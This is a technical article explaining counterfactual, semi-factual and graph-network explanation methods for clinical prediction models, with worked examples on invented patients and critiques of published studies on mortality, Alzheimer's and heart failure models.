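Using one donor at a time guarantees a set of replacements that changes the prediction, because replacing every series turns the patient into the donor. With 55 series, testing every way to replace up to five would take about 3.8 million predictions, while five rounds of the basic search need only 265. But the basic search can miss the smallest set when two series affect the prediction only together, since replacing either one alone appears to do nothing. Ates and colleagues also offer a faster search that starts from random sets of replacements and improves them by small random changes.

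Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, applied CoMTE to a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions. It predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Their settings differ from the original ones:

| | Ates and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 24 to 839 series | 55 features |
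| Donors | Nearest correctly classified training cases | 100 training cases sampled at random |
| Target | Desired class has a probability of 0.95 | Risk falls below the 95th percentile |
| Series replaced | Usually fewer than 3, at most 10 | 3 to 5 |

The first 95 is a probability and the second is a percentile rank, so an altered patient in the hospital study counts as a success just by leaving the riskiest 5%. That would include someone at the 94th percentile, whom few doctors would call safe.

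### A worked case

Daniel, an invented ward patient, has a predicted risk of 30%, and the 95th percentile of predicted risk is 5%. The donor is a patient with a low predicted risk. To keep the example short, the model uses only four series, each reduced to a single typical value.

| Series | Daniel | Donor | Daniel's risk if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 118 | 84 | 19.0% |
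| Respiratory rate (breaths per minute) | 28 | 18 | 14.8% |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 92 | 124 | 20.6% |
| Oxygen in the air he is given | 40% | 21% | 12.5% |

Oxygen lowers the risk most, so the search keeps that replacement (21% is ordinary air). It then tries adding each of the others:

- With oxygen replaced, adding respiratory rate gives 5.5%, heart rate 7.3% and blood pressure 8.0%. The search keeps respiratory rate.
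- With oxygen and respiratory rate replaced, adding heart rate gives 3.1% and blood pressure 3.4%. The search keeps heart rate and stops, because 3.1% is below the threshold.

Daniel's doctor would see three pairs of lines showing Daniel's values and the donor's for oxygen, respiratory rate and heart rate. Blood pressure isn't on the display, even though it also affects the prediction. Similarly, when Ates and colleagues tested CoMTE on simple models that used between five and nine known series, the explanations included only series the model used, but left some of them out. A doctor therefore shouldn't assume that the model ignores a series missing from the explanation.

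### Steering the change towards a prototype

Other methods adjust the patient's values freely instead of copying them. The smallest adjustment that changes a prediction may produce someone who still looks like a typical member of the original class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, counter this by pulling the altered patient towards a prototype of the other class. For a patient $x_0$ and a change $\Delta$, they minimise

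$$c\,L_{\text{pred}}+\beta\lVert\Delta\rVert_1+\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2+L_{\text{AE}}+L_{\text{proto}}$$

- $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the probability of the original class minus the highest probability of any other class. It rewards changing the prediction, up to a set margin, and $c$ controls its weight.
- $\beta\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes times $\beta$, which favours changing few features.
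- $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared changes, which discourages large ones.
- $L_{\text{AE}}$ is optional. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training cases and rebuild them, and penalises altered patients whom the autoencoder rebuilds badly.
- $L_{\text{proto}}$ is the squared distance from the altered patient to the nearest prototype of another class, times a weight $\theta$.

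If the method uses an autoencoder, the prototype is the average of the compressed forms of several nearby cases that the model places in the other class. Otherwise, it is a single nearby case from that class, which a doctor could look up.

Suppose the average and largest nucleus sizes in a tumour sample are both 2 units above the benign prototype's. Reducing only the largest by 1.5 units changes the prediction, and so does reducing both by 1.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the two terms that penalise the size of the change add up to 2.40 for the first option and 3.12 for the second, so a search without the prototype selects the first. After these changes, the squared distances to the prototype are 4.25 and 1.28. Including them with $\theta$ at 1 brings the totals to 6.65 and 4.40, so the search selects the second. This calculation assumes $L_{\text{pred}}$ is equal for both options and omits $L_{\text{AE}}$.

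Van Looveren and Klaise tested the method on 19 cases from a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. The prototype term cut the average search time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds. They also trained one autoencoder on each class and compared their errors in reconstructing the altered cases. With the prototype term, the new class's autoencoder went from 2.07 times the error of the original class's to 0.94 times, so the altered cases, which had looked more like their original class, now looked slightly more like their new one.

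The drawback was that more values changed. Some of these changes may make the case more typical without being needed to change the prediction. A developer can find the unnecessary changes by restoring each original value in turn and rerunning the model.

### Large changes that leave the prediction the same

A case can also be informative because the prediction *doesn't* change. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) reviews these cases, called semi-factuals. One of its examples is telling an intern that a tumour would still need surgery even if it were half the size.

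Daniel's table contains a semi-factual. If only his blood pressure were changed to the donor's normal value, his predicted risk would fall by almost a third, to 20.6%, but the model would still place him in the top 5%. A display that showed only the category would make blood pressure look irrelevant.

To find real semi-factuals, some methods first locate the nearest case with a different prediction. They then look for a case that has the patient's own prediction but lies as close as possible to the contrasting one. Aryal and Keane propose a simpler method that takes one feature at a time and gives each candidate with the same prediction the score

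$$\frac{\text{number of features that match}}{\text{total number of features}}+\frac{\text{gap in the chosen feature}}{\text{largest available gap}}$$

The method gives a high score to someone who is very different in the chosen feature and similar in everything else. Across seven datasets, it tended to find more distant cases than the older methods did. But in three of the datasets, every case it chose differed from the original in at least three features, so a reader couldn't tell which difference had left the prediction unchanged.

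Aryal and Keane also describe experiments in which "even if" statements made people less likely to see a factor as a cause, which is a reason to use them carefully. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) argues for adding information about other features, since someone who learns that loan size wasn't the main reason for a refusal will want to know what was. For Daniel, that means showing oxygen and respiratory rate next to blood pressure. Developers should also test the values in between, since the prediction can change more than once.

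### Real donors or generated cases

Each copied series was recorded from a real patient, so it can't contain impossible jumps in heart rate, and the doctor can read the rest of the donor's record. However, *M-CELS* (2024) criticises CoMTE for replacing entire series. If the model reacted only to Daniel's rapid breathing in the last two hours, replacing the whole day's readings would hide that.

Generated series can differ less from the original patient's than another real patient's series would, but they may be unrealistic. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) say in *GenFacts* that existing methods for several series at once often produce implausible or invalid results. Their generator improved plausibility by 18.7% over earlier methods, but they tested it on radar recordings of gestures and on handwriting, which gives little evidence of how it would perform on vital signs.

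With images, copying parts from a donor rarely makes sense, because a patch from another scan leaves visible seams. Explanations usually show either a whole real scan or a generated edit of the patient's own. *GANterfactual* generates edited scans with adversarial learning, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. An edited scan keeps Maria's anatomy, so the doctor can compare it directly with the original. But the generator may also change the texture or contrast of the whole image. Subtracting the original scan from the edited one shows where the changes are, and undoing those outside the nodule tests whether they affected the prediction.

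The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* calls lack of realism the main limitation of counterfactuals. Real scans from other patients are realistic, but they differ from the patient's own scan in many ways at once. Data from real patients seem the better default for tables and vital signs, and generated edits for images, provided someone checks what else the edit changed.

### Four ways the answer can mislead

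**Several answers can be equally small.** Daniel's search returned oxygen, respiratory rate and heart rate. Replacing oxygen, blood pressure and either respiratory rate (3.4% risk) or heart rate (4.5%) also works. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) points out that it isn't clear which of several valid counterfactuals to show, or how many. A developer can check for alternatives by banning one replaced series at a time and searching again. Here, only oxygen is in every answer, which is a firmer finding than any single set of three. Replacing the other three series but not oxygen leaves the risk at 5.5%.

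**The donor can be a poor choice.** Almost anyone can be a donor in the hospital study, because about 95 in 100 patients are below the 95th percentile of risk. A random sample of 100 from such a large dataset may contain nobody much like Daniel. If the donor were a healthy 25-year-old, the explanation would show only that the model would predict a lower risk if Daniel were well. Researchers can check the explanation by repeating the search with new samples and with the nearest suitable donors, then counting how often each series reappears in the explanation.

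**The combination may be impossible.** Ates and colleagues say that real donors guarantee realistic series, but this holds only for each series on its own. Suppose a model uses both systolic and diastolic pressure, and a patient's reading is 180/110. If the search replaces only the systolic value with a donor's 105, the result is 105/110, which is impossible because systolic pressure is by definition the higher value. A prototype-guided method in *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* (2020) has a similar problem, as it changed a patient's type of chest pain by −0.81, although the types are separate categories. Developers should replace linked measurements together and allow only real categories. They can then measure how far the altered patient is from the nearest real one. If that distance is unusually large for the dataset, the model is making a prediction for a kind of patient that was not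 in its training data.

**Some attributes can't change.** *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* lists three small changes that would move a patient from low to high risk, one of which is a higher age. *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series* (2022) says a valid counterfactual should modify only features that can change. Van Looveren and Klaise's method can hold chosen features fixed during the search, and developers can do the same in CoMTE by leaving those series out. But fixing age or sex hides how much the model depends on it. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) gives the example of a woman who would have received a loan had she been a man. This is good evidence of bias, even though it is useless to her as advice. A sensible check is to run the search twice, once with these attributes fixed and once with them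 free, and to label which results came from each search.

### A change in the prediction is not the effect of a treatment

The most serious mistake is to treat a counterfactual as medical advice. Daniel's predicted risk falls most when he gets less oxygen. Staff give extra oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so in the training data a high value is a sign of severe illness. The model is right to use it, but turning down Daniel's oxygen could kill him. Daniel's case is invented, but the example that Brown and colleagues print also combines less oxygen with a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate and higher blood pressure.

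*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) explains how a model's prediction differs from the true outcome. The prediction is always an effect of the model's inputs, because the model calculates it from them. The true outcome may instead cause the inputs or share a cause with them. For example, an infection can raise both Daniel's heart rate and his risk of dying. A drug that slowed his heart without treating the infection would improve his score but might not reduce his risk of dying.

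Some papers blur this distinction. *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* describes its counterfactual as the smallest changes a patient should make to improve the chances of *not being diagnosed* with heart disease. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) sets causal modelling aside as too difficult and looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. This is a reasonable way to study a classifier, but it can't support a treatment plan.

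A change that lowers a patient's predicted risk may not be good advice. Banerjee (2024), in *Generating Complex Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Models*, studied 1,706 patients with schizophrenia. In his model, a past suicide attempt combined with certain antipsychotic drugs lowered the predicted risk of death. He removed the 539 patients who had both characteristics and were still alive, refitted the model, and found that past attempts were no longer associated with lower mortality. This doesn't explain much, because removing only the survivors would make almost any characteristic appear to raise mortality. Banerjee suggests, as a hypothesis for other studies to test, that these patients may have received very good care after the attempt.

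Plausible advice is more dangerous because it may get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. Using data on 453,451 people in New Zealand, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, compared the change in predicted risk when they edited a cardiovascular model's inputs, for example from "current smoker" to "ex-smoker", with estimates of the causal effect. They estimated causal effects both from published studies and by comparing people in the data who had made the change with people who hadn't, after weighting the groups to make them similar.

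- **Stopping smoking:** The median risk among smokers was 3.9%. Changing the input lowered it to 2.5%, while the most cautious causal estimate was 2.8%.
- **Lowering cholesterol:** The median risk was 3.1%. Changing the input lowered it to 2.2%, while the most cautious causal estimate was 2.8%.
- **Lowering blood pressure:** The median risk was 4.9%, and the causal estimates alone ranged from 3.2% to 4.5%.

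For cholesterol, changing the input suggests a benefit three times as large as the most cautious causal estimate. The blood pressure result is a reason not to trust any one causal estimate too much. Causal methods also rely on assumptions, in particular that the researchers have accounted for whatever affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out conditions under which a model's response matches a causal effect, and warns about unobserved variables.

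Readers make this mistake even when the explanation describes only the model's prediction. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, told members of the public about a model that predicts salaries. Some participants also read counterfactuals, for example that the model would have predicted a higher salary for Tom if he had owned an office plant. For most of the nine factors, these participants were more willing to recommend the change to Tom, although they didn't consider the factors better predictors of salary. In a second experiment, a note saying that such systems learn correlations, not causes, reduced this willingness to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. The effect of the counterfactuals was fairly small, and clinicians reading about vital signs may be harder to mislead.

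Before anyone acts on a counterfactual, they should look for evidence from a trial or a careful causal study that changing the feature in patients changes the outcome. Without such evidence, the explanation should describe only the model and include a note like the one Tešić and Hahn tested. The note for Daniel could read: "With a lower oxygen setting in his record, the model would give a lower risk. This does not mean he needs less oxygen."

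## Testing one patient's prediction for the influence of other patients

Changing a patient's own values, as in Daniel's case, can't fully explain a prediction if the model also uses other patients' records. Models with a patient graph do this for every prediction. Each patient is a node, and the model mixes a patient's data with the data of the neighbours, the patients whom an edge joins to that node. (Yao, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Global Attention Graph Kernel Network Prediction of Drug Prescription*, use "patient graph" for a network of events in one person's medical history, which is a different thing.)

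### How a graph network mixes patients

The builder first needs a rule for drawing the edges. One common rule links each patient to the few most similar patients. Another gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 based on how similar they are. Edges can also record known relationships, such as that one patient is another's mother.

A graph network then updates every patient's embedding in one or more layers. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, divide each layer into three steps:

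$$m_{ij}=\text{MSG}(h_i,h_j,r_{ij}),\qquad M_i=\text{AGG}(\{m_{ij}\}),\qquad h_i^{\text{new}}=\text{UPDATE}(M_i,h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding of patient $i$ and $r_{ij}$ describes the relation between patients $i$ and $j$. The network computes a message $m_{ij}$ for each neighbour, combines the messages (usually by adding or averaging them), and merges the result with the patient's own embedding. Only direct neighbours can affect a prediction in a one-layer network, but adding a second layer lets the neighbours' neighbours affect it too.

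Ingrid, an invented patient at a memory clinic, has three neighbours, P, Q and R. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives each person a score from their own data and then averages Ingrid's score with her neighbours' scores. Positive scores point towards Alzheimer's disease. Ingrid's own score is −0.4, and her neighbours have +1.2, +1.0 and −0.2, so the average is

$$\frac{-0.4+1.2+1.0-0.2}{4}=0.4$$

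The standard conversion, $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, turns this average into a probability of 0.60, so the model predicts Alzheimer's. Without any edges, the average would be Ingrid's own −0.4 and the probability 0.40, so the model would not predict Alzheimer's.

### Removing edges

Edge removal measures how much a neighbour contributes by deleting the edge and running the model again. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, write the effect of the edge between $i$ and $j$ on patient $v$ as

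$$\Phi(v;G)-\Phi(v;G\setminus(i,j))$$

where $\Phi$ is the model's output and $G$ is the graph. The formula doesn't settle what happens to the average when an edge disappears. The model can average over the people who remain, or it can keep dividing by four and count the missing neighbour's score as zero.

| Edges removed | Ingrid's probability, average recomputed | Ingrid's probability, scores set to zero |
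|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| P (+1.2) | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Q (+1.0) | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| R (−0.2) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| P and Q | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The two versions can give effects in opposite directions. If R's score were +0.2, removing R would raise the recomputed average from 0.5 to 0.6, because R's score is below the average. Setting R's score to zero would instead lower the average to 0.45. Recomputing seems the better default, since it gives the result the model would produce if the edge had never existed. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) makes a similar point about weighted edges, that weakening one should also change how the network rescales the others.

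No single removal changes Ingrid's predicted class, so a developer who tested one edge at a time might conclude that her neighbours don't matter much. Removing P and Q together lowers the probability by 0.17, while their separate effects add up to only 0.11. It therefore makes sense to remove all the edges first and then look for the ones responsible.

In a network with two or more layers, deleting the edge between Ingrid and P may not exclude P, because P's data can still reach Ingrid through Q if P is also a neighbour of Q. A developer who wants to know how much P matters should remove P's node and all of its edges. If P was a training case, the model's weights will still reflect P's influence, and measuring that influence requires retraining the model without P or estimating the effect of doing so.

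A patient with no edges may also be unlike anyone the model saw in training. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (2022) tested integrated gradients, a method that measures how the output changes between a baseline graph and the real one, and found that a baseline with random edges gave much more faithful explanations than one with no edges. This suggests a second test for Ingrid, replacing her neighbours with randomly chosen patients. If her probability fell with no neighbours but not with random ones, the model would be responding to the presence of neighbours, whoever they are.

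### Masks and smallest deletions

GNNExplainer, the method from Ying and colleagues, weakens edges gradually instead of deleting them one by one. It multiplies each edge by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and adjusts the masks to preserve the original prediction with as few edges as possible. It can also learn a mask for the features. He and Mishne give the usual objective for edges as minimising

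$$\text{CrossEntropy}+\alpha\lVert\Omega\rVert_1+\beta H(\Omega)$$

where $\Omega$ contains the masks. Cross-entropy penalises moving away from the original prediction, the next term penalises large masks, and the last penalises masks that are far from both 0 and 1. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) calls this kind of search for a small informative part of the graph the dominant approach.

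With light penalties, Ingrid's masks would end up near 1 for P and Q and near 0 for R. If they reached exactly 1 and 0 and the model kept dividing by four, her probability would be 0.61, slightly higher than with the full graph. The explanation would therefore make the prediction look more decisive than it was.

He and Mishne prove that in a simple one-layer model, the best mask keeps exactly the neighbours whose data favour the predicted class. A neighbour whose data counted strongly against Alzheimer's would therefore get the same mask as one whose data made no difference. A developer can find the neighbours whose data count against the prediction by running the method again for the other class. He and Mishne also report that comparisons of graph explanation methods give mixed results, and cite one in which some methods did little better, if at all, than choosing edges at random.

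*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) searches for the fewest edge deletions that change the predicted class. For Ingrid, the answer is P and Q. The method balances a penalty for keeping the original class against a penalty for the number of edges deleted. It never removes the patient's own data, and it recomputes the network's averaging after each deletion.

Tests of the method used three artificial graphs that contained small known shapes, such as rings and grids. The network had to recognise which nodes belonged to a shape, so the edges inside the shapes were the correct explanation. For nodes that the network had placed in a shape, at least 94% of the method's explanations removed only edges inside the shapes.

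| Artificial graph | Nodes for which the method found no change of class | Edges removed on average | Edges removed on average by random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with rings | 21% | 2.09 | 4.70 |
| Tree with grids | 7% | 1.47 | 9.06 |
| Dense graph with house shapes | 39% | 2.39 | 503.31 |

Randomly deleting edges changed the class of every node, although it often removed far more edges than necessary. So when the method failed to find a set of edges whose deletion changed the class, such a set existed and the search had missed it. If the method finds no such set for a patient, the prediction may still depend on the neighbours.

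Deleting edges can't explain every prediction either. If Ingrid and all her neighbours had negative scores, deleting edges couldn't produce a prediction of Alzheimer's, but adding an edge to another patient might. *ATEX-CF* (2026) and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describe newer methods that add edges as well as delete them. An added edge should be one that the builder's rule could have produced. Otherwise the explanation describes the model's behaviour on a graph that would never occur in the clinic.

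### Why attention need not show influence

Some graph networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour. These attention weights are available as soon as the model makes a prediction, so they can seem like a convenient explanation for it.

Suppose an attention model gives Ingrid's own score of −0.4 a weight of 0.25, a neighbour with +1.2 a weight of 0.25, and a neighbour with +0.4 a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is again 0.4 and the probability 0.60. If the developer removes the neighbour with the most attention and rescales the other two weights, the average is still 0.4, because that neighbour's score equals the average of the other two. That neighbour therefore has no influence on the prediction, while removing the neighbour with a weight of only 0.25 lowers the probability to 0.53.

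Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found related problems in text models. Attention weights often didn't correlate with other measures of importance, and very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They propose tests of when attention is informative, such as replacing the learned weights with equal ones and comparing weights across several training runs. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still treats the question as unsettled for graph networks.

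Networks with several layers create a further difficulty, because the same edge gets a different weight in each layer. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, give an example in which an edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The plain average is 0.575. But what passes along the edge in the first layer must then get through the second, where it has a weight of only 0.25. The edge's total contribution is

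$$0.25+0.9\times0.25=0.475$$

In their experiments, this calculation was more faithful than the plain average. But it still tracks only the attention weights, not the content of the messages, so it wouldn't fix the problem in Ingrid's example. Attention can suggest which edges to remove first, and removing them shows whether they affect the prediction.

### An Alzheimer's classifier and eleven experts

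In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, Tekkesinoglu and Pudas (2024) combine removing edges with removing the patient's own features. Their patient graph contains 2,212 records from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease in the United States and Canada. Of these, 754 are from people with normal cognition, 1,095 from people with mild cognitive impairment and 363 from people with Alzheimer's.

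Each record has 13 features in five groups: demographics (age and gender), cognitive scores, other neuropsychological tests, brain imaging, and biomarkers and genetics. The cognitive scores measure memory, language and executive function, which includes planning. These three scores also determine the edges between records, and closer scores give a stronger edge. Some people have several records, so a patient's neighbour could be the same person at another visit, which may cause leakage.

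The network classified 80% of the test records correctly. It was weakest on mild cognitive impairment, where it got 35 of 95 wrong.

#### The three formulas

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas measure the effect of a single feature, a group of features, and the edges to all patients with a given diagnosis:

$$\text{Var}_i=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus T_i)$$

$$\text{GrpVar}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus T_{1,\dots,a})$$

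$$\text{EdgVar}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus E_c)$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of class $y$ for patient $x$, $T_i$ is one feature, $T_{1,\dots,a}$ are all the features in a group, and $E_c$ are the patient's edges to people with diagnosis $c$. A positive result means whatever was removed supported the prediction. The method also repeats the feature calculation for the second most likely class, so a doctor can compare the evidence for the two classes.

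The method removes a feature by marking it as missing and leaving it out of the calculation, and it removes edges by setting their weights to zero. The paper doesn't specify whether the network then rescales the remaining edges. If P and Q had Alzheimer's, the edge formula would give Ingrid 0.17 with rescaling and 0.14 without it.

The feature formula probably understates the importance of the cognitive scores. The paper describes removing a score from the patient's features but doesn't mention redrawing the edges that depend on it. If the edges aren't redrawn, Ingrid's memory score still determines who her neighbours are after it is removed. This could explain an odd result in the survey. For two patients whom the model correctly placed in the Alzheimer's class, the cognitive scores as a group contributed less than 1% in one case and counted against the prediction in the other.

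#### Stability and agreement with SHAP

To test whether similar patients get similar explanations, Tekkesinoglu and Pudas picked one difficult patient with mild cognitive impairment and examined that patient's neighbours with the same diagnosis. For each feature, they measured the gap between its highest and lowest influence among those neighbours. The table shows seven of the 13 features.

| Feature | Edge weight above 0.96 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.80 |
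|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.04 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Executive function | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Language | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gender | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Amyloid (positive or negative) | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Tau (positive or negative) | 0.39 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Genetic risk score | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The paper concludes from limited evidence that the explanations are stable for edge weights above 0.80. The most stable features include the three cognitive scores, but the edges connect people whose cognitive scores are already close, so this stability partly follows from how the graph was built. For each edge-weight threshold, the gaps run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they were rescaled separately. If so, the table can rank the features at one threshold but can't show whether explanations become less stable as patients become less similar. The table also covers only one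 patient's neighborhood.

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas compared their feature scores with those from SHAP, a widely used method that applies the idea behind data Shapley values to features instead of training cases. Across the test set, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92 for normal cognition and 0.94 for each of the other classes. Their method took 2.4 seconds per patient and SHAP took 52.3. The two methods differed on the genetic risk score in several examples, and for one patient with Alzheimer's, a positive tau test had a slightly negative SHAP score for the diagnosis. The simpler method looks like a good substitute for SHAP on this model, but the agreement doesn't prove that either is faithful, since both would miss the same effect if neither redrew the edges.

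#### What the experts judged

In a survey, eleven experts in Sweden, including geriatricians, neuroradiologists and researchers, diagnosed five patients from their data before seeing the model's prediction and explanation. The model had classified all five correctly. The experts were right in 43 of 55 diagnoses, and most of their mistakes involved mild cognitive impairment.

In 71% of the 55 responses, the experts accepted both the prediction and the reasons for it. In 14% they accepted the prediction but not the reasons, and in 15% they rejected the prediction. In 12 responses the expert had made a wrong diagnosis, and in eight of those the expert rejected the model's. Those eight are about 15% of the 55 responses, so they account for every rejection. The experts' agreement with the model therefore depended heavily on whether they had made the same diagnosis.

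The 71% is evidence that the explanations were plausible. The experts could judge whether the reasons made medical sense, but they couldn't check whether the model had used them. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas acknowledge that agreement might have been different for misclassified patients, whose explanations could still look sensible. The experts rated only the feature-based explanations, so the 71% doesn't apply to the edge formula. The paper's chart of patient groups is meant to show how similar a patient is to each group, which differs from how much the patients in that group influenced the prediction.

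In another part of the survey, the experts looked at five new patients and guessed what the model would predict. They were right in 35 of 55 guesses. Some expected the model to rely on brain imaging more than it did. Their median rating was 5 out of 10 for whether they would trust the system, and 8 for whether the explanations helped them understand how it reaches a decision.

The survey was most useful for exposing the model's reliance on demographics. One expert asked, "It is MCI [mild cognitive impairment] because the gender is male?" In four of the five new cases, the influence of demographics was between 12% and 34%, sometimes for the prediction and sometimes against it. The model may have learned peculiarities of the sample, because the people with MCI were 58% male and younger on average than the other groups. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas suggest asking experts how much weight to give each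 type of data and building those weights into the graph. Dropping age and gender would be simpler, and a model trained without them did almost as well, with an F1 score of 79.8% compared with 81.6%.

### Four heart failure patients

*Graph Neural Networks for Heart Failure Prediction* (Boll, Amirahmadi and colleagues, 2024) uses attention to examine a model that predicts whether a patient will have heart failure at the next hospital visit. Its graph contains 4,760 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Each diagnosis, procedure and drug has an embedding of 300 numbers, and averaging these gives an embedding for each visit and then for each patient. Edges connect each patient to the three most similar patients by cosine similarity. A patient can have more than three neighbours, because they may also be among the three most similar to someone else.

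Boll and colleagues' best model was a graph transformer, a network with a more elaborate form of attention. To see how it used the graph, they picked one random patient for each combination of true and predicted outcome.

| Patient | Neighbours | Attention to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| True negative: no heart failure, none predicted | Similar patients without heart failure | High |
| True positive: heart failure, correctly predicted | Similar patients with heart failure | Very low |
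| False negative: heart failure, missed | All without heart failure | Low |
| False positive: no heart failure, but predicted | Included patients with heart failure | High for those with heart failure |

Boll and colleagues conclude that the correct prediction of heart failure was based mainly on the patient's own record, which included advanced atherosclerosis, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease. They attribute the false positive partly to the model's high attention to neighbours with heart failure. But the misclassified patient's own record listed high blood pressure, atrial fibrillation and several heart operations, so the model might have made the same mistake without any neighbours.

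The missed patient and the neighbours all had severe infections and breast cancer. Because the attention weights on the neighbours were low, Boll and colleagues think the patient's unusual record probably caused the error. This is slightly more convincing than the account of the false positive, because a high weight shows only that a neighbour could have mattered, while a low weight limits how much it can contribute unless the message itself is very large.

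Removing edges would test these accounts directly. If the false positive disappeared without the edges to patients with heart failure, those neighbours were necessary for the mistake. The true negative is also worth testing because its predicted probability of heart failure was 0.44, close to the threshold of 0.5, so a small contribution from the neighbours could have decided the class. Boll and colleagues say that attention needs further investigation as an explanation. Four patients are also too few to establish how the model usually behaves.

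The paper presents the graph model's interpretability as an advantage over a random forest, which was almost as accurate on one of the main measures. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms, was 0.513 for the random forest and 0.517 for the graph model. The advantage in interpretability depends on whether the attention weights show what they appear to show.

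### When the edges are family ties

*Characterizing personalized effects of family information on disease risk* (Wharrie, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph whose edges represent kinship, so they don't depend on a choice of similarity measure. The data come from a Finnish registry of over seven million people. The model uses a person's records and those of their parents, grandparents, siblings, aunts, uncles and cousins to predict whether that person will develop a disease within about ten years.

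The table compares three models by AUROC. All three use the person's age, sex and medical history.

| Disease | No family data | Family history as ordinary features | Family graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 0.763 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.675 | 0.689 | 0.700 |
| Depression | 0.647 | 0.651 | 0.655 |
| Asthma | 0.653 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.653 |

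The graph helps a little for every disease, but for most diseases a simple list of affected relatives provides much of the benefit.

Wharrie and colleagues adapted GNNExplainer to score relatives instead of edges. This suits families because a mother's record can still affect the patient's prediction through a sibling when the direct edge is removed. In tests on artificial families, their most accurate model had edges between all blood relatives, which creates many such indirect paths.

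The method also scores each relative's medical history. For heart disease, the important features of parents included blood pressure drugs, statins, diabetes and other heart conditions. To check these scores, Wharrie and colleagues retrained graph networks using only the top 20, 50 or 100 features of parents. On average, the area under the precision-recall curve was 19.5% higher than with features chosen by logistic regression. This shows that the chosen features help to predict heart disease, but not that they explain any one prediction. The test may also favour features that suit a graph network, since a graph network was used both to select the features and to evaluate them.

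The explanations raise a privacy problem that removing names can't solve. If a doctor told a patient that an aunt's psychiatric history had raised the predicted risk of depression, the patient would know whose history it was. For privacy reasons, Wharrie and colleagues publish only averages for each type of relative. Their method can explain one person's prediction, but the paper contains no individual example for readers to check.

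### Keeping or redrawing the edges

Editing a patient's blood test results can change their neighbours in a similarity graph, where the edges depend on patient data, but not in a graph of family ties. Anyone who tests a similarity graph by editing a patient's values therefore has to specify whether they keep the old edges or recompute them.

Suppose Ingrid's memory score were better and her own score fell from −0.4 to −0.6. If the edges stayed the same, her average would become 0.35. But a better memory score would also make her less similar to P and Q. If the builder's rule replaced them with two healthier patients whose scores are −0.5 and −0.7, her average would be −0.5.

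| Ingrid's memory score | Edges | Probability of Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.60 |
| Better | Kept | 0.59 |
| Better | Redrawn | 0.38 |

Ingrid's memory score hardly seems to matter if her old edges are kept, but it changes the predicted class if they are redrawn. Both results are correct. The first isolates the effect of her own features, and the second shows what the clinic's system would predict if she came in with a better score. A developer should report both where possible, because the difference between them shows how much of the effect comes from changing neighbours.

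The same choice arises when a developer removes a neighbour. If each patient must have three neighbours and P leaves the database, the fourth most similar patient takes P's place. If that patient's score is +0.9, Ingrid's probability would be 0.58, compared with 0.53 with only Q and R. The drop to 0.58 measures how much the system depends on having P's record. An explanation should usually report the drop to 0.53, which measures how much P contributed to the prediction that the doctor saw.

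Some systems redraw the edges automatically. *APC-GNN++* (Berkani, 2025) classifies types of diabetes by building a small graph for each new patient from the ten most similar training cases. Editing the patient's values and rerunning the whole procedure therefore gives the prediction with redrawn edges. To get the prediction with the original edges, the developer has to save the original ten neighbours and their edge weights.

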